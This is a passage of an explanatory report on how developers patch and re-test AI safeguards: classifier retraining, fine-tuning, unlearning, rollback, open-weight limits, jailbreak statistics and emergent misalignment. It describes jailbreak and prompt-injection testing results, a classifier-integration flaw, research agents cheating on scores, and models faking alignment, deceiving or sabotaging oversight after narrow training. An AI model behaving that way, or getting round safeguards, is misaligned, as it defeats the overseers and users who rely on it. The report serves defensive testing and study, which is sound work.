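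For a model that acts on its own, the most useful quick change may be to restrict its permissions. The Frontier Model Forum lists requiring a person's approval before the model runs code, restricting its access to networks and files, and limiting how long it can work unsupervised. These limits reduce the damage from a failure even if nobody yet understands its cause, but they disrupt customers whose products depended on the restricted functions.

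### Retraining a classifier

To retrain a classifier, a developer collects examples of the attack, generates many similar ones, and trains the classifier to distinguish them from ordinary requests. The main model's weights stay the same, so earlier findings about its knowledge still apply. But claims about what the safeguards stop and how often they block ordinary requests need new evidence.

#### Learning from one example

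The experiment by Peng and colleagues is old for the field, but it still clearly shows that this can work. They used six known types of jailbreak and three models of the time, including GPT-4o. For each type, they gave the defence a few successful attacks, sometimes only one, and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then tested the patched system on new attacks of the same type and on altered versions that the defence had not been given.

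With one example of each type of attack, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same attacks by 99.6% on average, and that of the altered versions by 93.6%. Much of this reduction came from the imitations. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without them and 1.3% with the full set. A simpler patch, a filter for suspicious text patterns, also did well on attacks it had seen, but its effectiveness fell much more on the altered versions.

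Refusals of harmless requests barely rose. The researchers suspect this result slightly understates the increase, because they trained the classifier on the same collection of everyday ChatGPT requests they used to measure refusals.

The gap between the two success figures fairly illustrates how a classifier patch fails, since attackers respond to a block by changing the attack. The researchers had also designed the altered attacks in advance, without studying the new classifier for a way round it. Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knew the method might design an attack to exploit it. They also assume that the company can spot a successful jailbreak after the fact, which is often difficult. Their approach fits harms that take repeated use to cause, because the company has time to react, but even a fast patch comes too late if a single answer could do great damage.

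Anthropic says it can fix jailbreaks in its own products in much the same way, by generating synthetic attacks that resemble a discovered one and training a new classifier on them. The improved cyber classifier for Fable 5 was ready within about two and a half weeks of the government's order, though Anthropic may be able to work faster than that. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity.

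#### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design behind the classifiers that Anthropic retrains in this way. The design starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. In chemistry, for example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model turns these rules into many example questions and answers, and the classifiers are trained on them. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

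Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The company estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though some extracted part of the harmful information.

This early version refused far too many harmless requests for ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%, but they tested it only with automated attacks. The 3,000 hours of human effort and the 0.38-point increase in refusals therefore come from tests of different systems,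 and combining them would make the design look better than either test showed.

One report from the early version looked like a universal jailbreak but turned out to be a fault in how Anthropic had connected the parts. The classifier correctly flagged the harmful answers, but users still received up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the flag. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this, which is a good reason to find out which part failed before choosing a patch.

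#### The January 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that testers found through continued testing. The attacks worked because the older classifiers judged requests and answers separately. The replacement classifier evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. This required more computation, so the team added a lightweight check that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

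The team tested four systems in turn. It counted a finding as high-risk if the attack got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and as universal if the attack did this for all eight.

| System | High-risk findings | Attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Real requests refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
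| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check first | 5 | 569,000 | None in the bounty programme, some by experts outside it | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final production system | 1 | 198,000 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The figure of more than 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak comes from the final system. That system uses only 3.5% of the computation the previous generation needed, but its improvement in security over the system before it is less clear. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 findings, so the single finding in the final system could easily be due to chance. Testers in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak in the earlier system, but experts outside the programme later found one with a lot of effort and automated tools, so the blank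 in the last row doesn't establish that the final system has none.

The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, a reduction of more than sevenfold. Compared with their own measurement of the previous generation, 0.073%, the reduction is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less. None of these figures is strictly a false-positive rate, because some of the requests may have been correctly blocked.

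Even an imperfect classifier can make a jailbreak less useful. Two of the attacks that got past the previous generation of classifiers forced the model to work so awkwardly that its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Cunningham and colleagues are only partly reassured by this, because the loss varied so much between attacks that they think someone will probably find one that reduces the model's performance less.

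In the system before the final one, a small separate language model did a low-compute first check. The final system instead uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes the main model's internal calculations as input rather than its text, so the safeguard depends on the main model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of a model. A developer that retrains the main model to fix one flaw may therefore unintentionally weaken the probe, and should test the two together.

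### Training the model further

Some flaws are hard for an outside filter to catch because each answer can look ordinary, as when a model agrees with whatever the user believes or states something it has other grounds to treat as false. The developer then has to change the model itself, usually by training it on examples of better answers or by rewarding answers that people or other models prefer.

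#### Automated repair of ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI systems could design such repairs. The ten failures they studied included deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), leaking personal information, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and complying with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open model, using a single chip for about half an hour. The agents then saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

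The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. They overtook the best proposals from experienced human researchers after about six hours on average, although the humans could not revise theirs. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run. If results like these hold for large models, designing a repair could become quick and cheap, and most of the remaining time would go into checking it.

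The study is also a useful example of how to do that checking. Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests of the same failure from different sources, and combined the scores so that a method got zero if it failed to improve on even one test. When they let the agents train against only one test, the repair didn't carry over to others. They kept a further test hidden from the agents, and used an automated auditor called Petri to hold longer simulated conversations with the repaired model. They also repeated the methods on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvement held up on the hidden test for all ten failures, and in the simulated conversations in almost every case.

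To catch side effects, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This standard was generous. A method failed only if the whole range of statistical uncertainty for the new score lay below the old one, so a modest loss could pass. They also acknowledge that the three tests don't cover most of what people use a model for.

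The larger problem is that fixing one failure can make another worse. The researchers give the example of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a request and can entrench bad tendencies the model already has. Most of their experiments fixed one failure at a time. In a separate trial on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they had the agent work on all ten failures at once. They rejected any method that made one of the failures significantly worse, or that made the model refuse more harmless requests or notice more often that it was being tested. The agent closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

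A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. A team under a deadline can unintentionally do the same by re-running a noisy test until the patch passes. Whoever decides whether a patch works should keep some tests that its designers, human or otherwise, have never seen.

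#### Suppressing a behaviour without removing its cause

Chen and colleagues measured what the models did, and a model can stop doing something while remaining able to do it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying abilities alone. Its evidence is that people can easily undo the training, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples. Jailbreaks are evidence of the same thing, since a model that refuses a direct question but answers a disguised one must already have had the answer.

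Representation rerouting is a more ambitious method that alters a model's internal workings to disrupt its production of harmful answers. It did well in tests, but Peng and colleagues report that people publicly broke it within hours of its release.

The cause is harder to see when the flaw is bad behaviour rather than forbidden knowledge. A model may learn to do well on whatever the training rewards without acquiring the goal the developer intended. The Forum includes the possibility that a model fakes the desired behaviour to avoid further changes. In either case it would pass a re-test that resembled the training. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether their repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, which most commercial models go through. A developer that patches a model this way could bring the old flaw back with an unrelated update.

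Training that suppresses a behaviour under both ordinary use and determined attack is still very useful, and for many failures it's the only repair available. But a developer shouldn't record a suppressed behaviour as a removed one. If the audit's conclusion relied on the model being unable to do something, training the model to refuse doesn't restore that conclusion.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning is, in principle, the only patch that removes the cause of a dangerous answer, because a model that doesn't know how to make a weapon can't explain it, whatever the attacker writes. Developers try to remove this knowledge from an already trained model by training over it or by changing how the model accesses it internally.

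The Frontier Model Forum treats unlearning as exploratory. Someone who can retrain the model may restore the lost ability with a small set of examples. The model may also infer the missing facts from related ones it still has, or a user may supply them in the conversation. Filtering the dangerous material out of the training data has some of the same limits, and it comes too late to patch a deployed model because the developer would have to train a new one.

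Unlearning can also hinder legitimate work. Knowledge of pathogens that might help someone make a weapon also helps researchers develop vaccines, and it is hard to remove the dangerous ability from a model without losing the useful one. After unlearning, testers should therefore revisit the audit's findings about what the model can do. They need to check that the dangerous ability is gone, even after a deliberate attempt to restore it, and that related useful abilities remain. The Forum says developers currently rely more on measures around the deployed model, which they find easier to put in place and assess.

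### Going back to an earlier version, or withdrawing the model

If an update introduced the flaw, the provider can restore the previous version, which someone may already have audited. That audit's conclusions apply only if the provider restores the whole configuration, including the old classifiers, tools and settings as well as the old weights. If the provider combines old weights with new safeguards, nobody has tested that combination, and a probe trained on the newer model may not work on the older one at all.

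Even if the developer restores the older version exactly, the conditions of its audit no longer hold, because attackers have learned new methods since then. The rollback may also reopen other holes that the update had closed. It won't fix a flaw that the older version already had, so the developer should run the reported attack on that version before rolling back.

A provider can also send only risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when a classifier on Fable 5 blocks a request. Anthropic used Opus 4.8 as the substitute for cyber requests in July and Opus 5 for biology requests in August. Users still get an answer, and most requests still go to the stronger model. The safety of this approach depends on the substitute being too weak to do much harm. Opus 4.8 could match the Amazon findings in Anthropic's own tests, so sending it those requests makes sense mainly if the answers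 were as harmless as Anthropic maintains.

Withdrawal stops all misuse that runs through the provider, and the provider doesn't need to understand the flaw to do it. It also takes the model away from legitimate users, including the security teams who defend against the attacks in question. A provider can limit this harm by keeping access open for a small group of trusted users. Withdrawal only gives the provider time to prepare one of the other patches, because the vulnerability returns if the provider restores the same configuration.

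### When anyone can download the weights

Nearly all of these patches assume that the provider controls the computers the model runs on. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by letting anyone download the weights and run them. The developer can take down its own download page, but it can't change or delete the copies people already have, and anyone with a copy can post the files again. A corrected version replaces the old one only if the user installs it, and people who want to use the flaw have good reason not to.

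The safeguards are just as hard to enforce. A user running the model on their own machine can leave out the classifier, ignore the recommended system prompt, and train away the refusals with a few dozen examples. Companies with a reputation to protect may follow the licence terms, but criminals won't. Someone who stole a closed model could also run it without its protections, which Anthropic gives as a reason for guarding its weights.

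How much a developer can still achieve by patching an open model depends on whom the flaw hurts. Suppose a company has built a customer-service tool on an open model that obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. The company will want the corrected weights because it is the victim, so the developer can publish them with a clear warning, much as a software maker would. If the flaw instead helps users do something harmful, only people who were never going to exploit it will switch to the corrected weights.

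The developer should publish the corrected version anyway, and replace the model on any service it runs itself. It can ask companies that host the model to do the same, and release separate safeguards for them to install. Meta offers its Llama Guard classifiers and a tool that checks generated code for security flaws, and Google offers its ShieldGemma classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum points out that businesses using open models can combine several such tools to build their own defences.

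The remaining options are outside the model. A developer can warn organisations that attackers are likely to target, or support measures that make the attack harder, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. For its next model, it can filter the training data and offer access through its own service for a while before publishing the weights. That period gives outsiders a chance to find flaws while the developer can still fix them for everyone.

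An audit of an open-weight model should therefore assume that someone will remove the safeguards. The auditors need to train away the refusals themselves and measure what the model can do without them. If they did that and found the result acceptable, they will learn little new about misuse from a later jailbreak. If they relied on the model refusing, one working jailbreak can undermine the entire misuse assessment, and the developer can't patch the copies already in circulation.

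## Testing whether the patch works

Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new Fable 5 classifier comes from the easiest test of a patch, because the test uses the same technique that Anthropic built the patch to block. Real attackers will try other wordings, spread a request over a long conversation, or study the patch for gaps. The re-test has to imitate these attacks as closely as possible.

### From the reported prompt to a determined attacker

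Testers can work through four stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. They replay the reported prompts exactly, many times each, because a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.
2. They reword the prompts, translate them, and apply the same technique to other forbidden requests.
3. They spread the attack over longer conversations and, if the product lets the model browse or run code, over tasks in which it does so.
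4. Skilled testers who know what the patch changed try to get round it.

If a patch fails one stage of testing, the developer can repair it before starting the next. Testers should also run the old configuration alongside the new one. If the reported prompts no longer work on the old configuration either, something in the test has changed, and a clean result on the new one doesn't show that the patch works.

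FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer should therefore keep every confirmed attack and replay it on later models too.

Passing the first stage, a replay of the attack, is weak evidence that a patch will pass the last, where testers choose their prompts after seeing what the patch blocks and keep only the ones that work. Suppose a patch blocks 999 out of 1,000 wordings of an attack. It will pass almost any replay, but a tester who finds the remaining wording can use it every time and share it with others.

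The later stages also take longer. According to CNAS, UK AISI needed days rather than hours to extend its Fable 5 jailbreak to longer tasks, so a one-afternoon re-test could easily miss that kind of failure.

### Single messages and whole conversations

Research that Cisco published in May 2026 shows how much the third stage can change a result. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco attacked 15 closed models from five companies, using 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations. These are some of the success rates:

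| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 resisted attacks slightly better than Opus 4.6 on single prompts but clearly worse in conversations. Only Amazon's three models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts. Testers therefore can't estimate a model's resistance in one setting from its resistance in the other, even roughly, and a patch for a flaw that appears in conversation needs to be tested in conversation.

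Model settings also affect test results. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. Reasoning was off by default, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. If a developer tested the old version with reasoning off and the patched version with it on, the patch would get credit for an improvement that came from the change in settings.

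These figures aren't a reason for alarm about weapons. Cisco tested the models without the extra safeguards that companies add to their products, and the content that got through most often included profanity and hate speech. Newer models have also replaced most of the models it tested. The most useful result is the gap between the two kinds of test.

Cisco proposes that a company hold back a release if the success rates of the most effective kinds of attack rise by more than three percentage points. It also proposes that people review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, as the rates did for eight of the 15 models. The three-point rule is sensible for patches, but it needs large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 13%, testers need about 1,800 prompts before the patch and another 1,800 after it. Cisco averaged only 97 conversations per model.

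### Testing the version that will go live

A patch can also pass its tests on a system that customers don't use. The main jailbreak evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is run on the model without its production classifiers. This shows how much the model's own training contributes to resisting jailbreaks, but the score wouldn't change if OpenAI retrained a classifier to fix a vulnerability.

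The clearest case of a re-test going wrong this way came after UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the technique took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model without that verification.

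OpenAI had also hired outside testers for separate campaigns, and the launch configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had found and confirmed. But those were known attacks, so this is mostly a first-stage result. Nobody has published how long UK AISI would have needed to break the corrected version, which would be the most useful figure to compare with six hours.

A provider can fairly easily keep testers from using the wrong version by recording a version number for each part of the configuration and giving them the list. Before they start, the testers can send a request that only the new safeguard should block. If the request gets through, they have the wrong version.

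### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a patched safeguard still fails on 1% of attempts. Its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. A run of 299 trials without a failure therefore rules out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean trials the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, if *n* is reasonably large. For ten clean trials, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26%.

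The same formula shows what a given failure rate means for an attacker who can keep trying:

| True failure rate | Clean trials needed to rule it out | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts works | Chance that at least one of 1,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A hundred attempts without a failure would support a claim of only about 97%, so a figure like Anthropic's 99% needs a larger test.

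A team that sees one failure needs 473 trials in total to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and a team that sees two needs 628. The team also has to set its rule for passing the patch before testing. A patch that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a single 299-trial test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once if the team runs the test ten times.

Testing also requires a grader, usually another model, to decide which answers count as failures. GPT-5.5 seemed to get worse at handling hateful content, scoring 0.868 against 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI investigated and found that the grader had marked down translations of hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, even a perfect patch will show about three failures in 299 trials. People should read every apparent failure. They should also read a sample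 of the passes, because a grader that misses harmful answers does more damage than one that flags acceptable ones.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

All of these numbers are valid only if the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the next, which is rarely true in tests of patches. Suppose testers take 30 attack ideas and write ten versions of each. If versions of the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction from survey statistics divides the 300 trials by 5.5, leaving the equivalent of about 55 independent trials. A run with no successful attacks then rules out a failure rate of just over 5%, not 1%. Adding new ideas helps much more than adding rewordings.

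Very different situations can also produce the same average. A failure rate of 1% might mean that every attack has a 1% chance of working, or that 1% of attacks always work and the rest always fail. If every attack occasionally works, an attacker has to keep trying, and the provider may notice. If only certain attacks work, repeating a blocked one gains nothing, but anyone who learns a working one gets through on the first try. Testers can distinguish the two cases by running each prompt several times and reporting the results for each prompt.

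Layers of safeguards raise the same problem. If the model's training misses 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 1%, only 0.1% get past both when their failures are unrelated, but 1% do when every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the model. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely, but attackers look for attacks that get past both. *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), Help Net Security's summary of the International AI Safety Report, describes tests in which layered defences collapsed once attackers wrote prompts aimed at each filter in turn.

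A patch that blocks only some harmful exchanges can still stop a long attack. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will soon struggle. If each exchange succeeded 90% of the time and a single block ended the attempt, a task of 50 exchanges would succeed only 0.5% of the time. This protection is lost if the attacker has a universal jailbreak that works for the whole conversation, or can retry after a block. For long tasks, testers should therefore record how far the attacker got as well as whether the model gave any single harmful answer.

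### The picture in December 2026

The largest recent sample comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, which also runs attack competitions. Between 16 and 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, or on 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, a thousand independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

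The attempts weren't independent. If every message had had the same 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent 200 would have broken something. Only 1,179 people broke anything, about a quarter of the total, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but skill and the reuse of working attacks must explain part of the difference. A re-test by unskilled testers could therefore produce a huge number of failed attacks and still miss what a few skilled testers would find.

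Gray Swan's tests of chemical and biological safeguards measure the chance that a single attempt breaks them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which Gray Swan tested in November, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. These safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting.

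For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, the tracker measures how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. iAfrica reports rates from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Argon's 2.3% isn't comparable with the single-attempt figures, because it works out at about 0.16% per attack if the attacks were independent. Any result a developer publishes for a patch should therefore state the number of attempts.

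### Counting the harmless requests

A classifier that blocked everything would pass all four stages, so testers also have to measure how much the patch worsens the service for ordinary users. If a service receives ten million harmless requests a day and a patch raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, the number of harmless requests blocked each day rises from 10,000 to 30,000.

If a patch raises the share of harmless requests that are blocked from 0.1% to 0.3%, a small test will probably miss the change. Among 1,000 harmless requests, testers would expect one block before the patch and three after it, a difference that chance often produces. Among 10,000, they would expect 10 and 30, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

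The extra blocks will also fall mainly on people whose normal work resembles the attack, so a random sample of traffic can look fine even when one profession can no longer use the product. When OpenAI asked outside advisers which security work its safeguards should not block, they named tasks such as reproducing a crash and checking that a software fix works. The test set for any cyber patch should include requests like these alongside a sample of ordinary traffic.

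Both error rates have to come from the same version at the same settings, because a developer can usually improve one by making the other worse. The biology training in GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. On OpenAI's tests of the model without its classifiers, the share of harmless requests it handled without needless refusal rose from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 to 98.9%, while the share of severe requests it handled safely fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. That may well be a good trade, especially with classifiers behind the model, but a reader who saw only one figure would be misled.

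### The price of finding the next jailbreak

Success rates depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose. A developer can instead measure how much it costs to find a successful attack before and after the patch. FAR.AI used this measure in July to compare companies. Finding a successful attack cost about $58 on Grok 4.5, while a search costing more than $14,200 found none on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same search would work for comparing two versions of one model.

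If a patch blocks only the reported technique, the price of finding a working one should hardly change, because the search will soon find another. FAR.AI found 448 techniques on Grok, and blocking one could leave the other 447, though a good repair might remove many that exploit the same weakness. A large rise in price would be much better evidence of a general repair than a 99% block rate on one technique.

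The price is a limited measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that it reflects a low-skilled attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and that FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold. The price also varies by subject, and fell to $24 for Grok on cyberattacks alone, so testers should measure it in the field where the flaw appeared. They should search both versions in the same week, since the cost of running models changes. A developer that trains against the toolkit will raise the price but may not stop attackers who use other tools.

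A search that finds nothing has the same weakness as any other clean run. FAR.AI's 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol all failed, but that is still consistent with a success rate of about 0.3%, and the estimate covers only attacks of that kind. The security vendor Penligent reports in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI then fixed the ones UK AISI had reported, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version. Even so, a cheap automated search can find nothing in a model that government experts can break.

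The hours of expert work needed for a jailbreak are a better measure for the last stage. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests in which the time to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison. AISI still broke every system it tested, so a pass/fail result would not have shown the improvement.

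Testers who broke the old version may break the new one faster even if it is stronger, because they start with what they learned the first time. A second team that is new to the model gives a fairer comparison with the first result, while the original team better shows what an experienced attacker could do.

### Who should run the tests

The developer should handle the first three stages because it has the old configuration, can start within minutes, and can run far more attempts than anyone else. OpenAI says it reproduces, fixes and re-tests jailbreaks as people report them. It also says it used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. But a developer wants its patch to pass, and its staff tend to test for the failures they had in mind when they built the patch.

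The person who found the flaw is well placed to confirm that it has been fixed, because they know which details made the technique work and may notice if the developer has replayed it wrongly. Asking them takes little effort, and a developer has few good reasons not to. The finder is less suited to the rest of the testing. They may search the same places again, and a bounty for each new finding could tempt them to hold back a variant to report later.

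An outside team should do the last stage when the flaw is universal or could lead to severe harm. It needs the final configuration, a description of the patch, and permission to publish its numbers. CAISI's reported praise for Fable's safeguards included no numbers. Public trackers offer a different kind of independence. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan pays for its own public evaluations and controls the findings, although it has also developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. But a tracker tests models on its own schedule, so a company can't rely on it to check a patch before release.

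For a narrow, low-severity flaw, the developer and whoever found it can usually test the patch themselves. For a serious flaw, the outside team should have at least as long to test the patch as the first break took, and preferably several times as long. If experts needed six hours to defeat the old safeguards, a two-hour re-test that finds nothing is little evidence that the new ones are better.

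## Testing what else the patch changed

A patch can make a model worse at something nobody had linked to the flaw, even if it blocks the reported attack, withstands attacks by skilled testers and lets similar harmless requests through.

### Why retraining spreads and a new classifier mostly doesn't

Developers often repair a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. All of the model's answers depend on the same weights, so fine-tuning can also change its answers on other subjects. Training favours any adjustment that makes the desired answers more likely, even one much broader than the developer intended. For example, a model that learns to decline one kind of question may become slightly more likely to decline other questions too.

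Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs of this inside models. They compared internal calculations before and after narrow fine-tuning, on both the training prompts and separate test prompts. The calculations shifted in similar directions on both sets of prompts, with moderate to high overlap.

Retraining a classifier that reads text can change which requests are refused, but it gives the developer little reason to retest the main model's mathematical ability or honesty. The developer can confirm that the main model's weights haven't changed by comparing the file with the audited one. If blocked requests go to a weaker model, as they do on Fable 5, that model's answers need checking too.

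That check would miss a steering patch, which changes the model's internal calculations at run time but not its stored weights. Steering directly affects the model's answers, so testers should treat it like retraining.

### Ordinary training that weakened refusals

An early demonstration of side effects came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on public collections of everyday instructions that nobody had designed to cause harm. Before and after, they gave each model 330 forbidden requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. These are the shares of answers that got the most harmful grade:

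| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2, LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

A single pass through the data was enough to cause the damage. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected categories, so a developer who re-tested only the others would have underestimated the damage. Adding between 250 and 1,000 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses to around 20%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning.

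Both models are long obsolete, and the training taught them to follow instructions, which works against refusing. Most safety patches make a model refuse more, but some reduce needless refusals, and a newer experiment is more relevant to those. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, trained two models of about seven billion weights to stop refusing in one area, then measured refusals in six others.

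Targeting a general category of unsafe requests in the Mistral model cut its refusal rate in that category from 94% to 37%. Its refusal rate also fell from 67% to 10% for cybersecurity requests and from 96.5% to 39.5% for biased content. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, dropped by about one point. Adding examples of the refusals to be kept fully restored the refusal rate for cybersecurity requests but raised the rate for biased content only to 56.5%.

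This was a harsher change than a real correction, which would trim mistaken refusals and keep the rest. But Mushtaq and colleagues chose which version to keep partly by checking that the exam score hadn't fallen much, and that check gave no warning. They also found that areas that overlapped more inside the original model tended to decline more. A developer could use that overlap to decide which areas to re-test first.

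### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to coding (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Researchers call this side effect emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour produces worse behaviour in areas the training never covered.

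In control experiments, Betley's team found that training on secure answers to the same requests didn't cause the effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The insecure code alone couldn't explain the result, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

#### When it appears, and when it doesn't

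*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when a reasoning model was rewarded for bad answers, and in versions of the models that had never had safety training. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health examples were wrong, but with code it required three quarters. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can also cause the effect.

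The effect depends on the training data and the model. None of the correct datasets that Wang and colleagues used as controls produced it. Training a model to cheat on real coding tasks made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that within the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, training on insecure code has the effect only in versions specialised for coding.

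Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers would then strengthen the characters who give such answers, along with their other behaviors. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues suggesting that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the narrow kind.

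#### How little training reverses it

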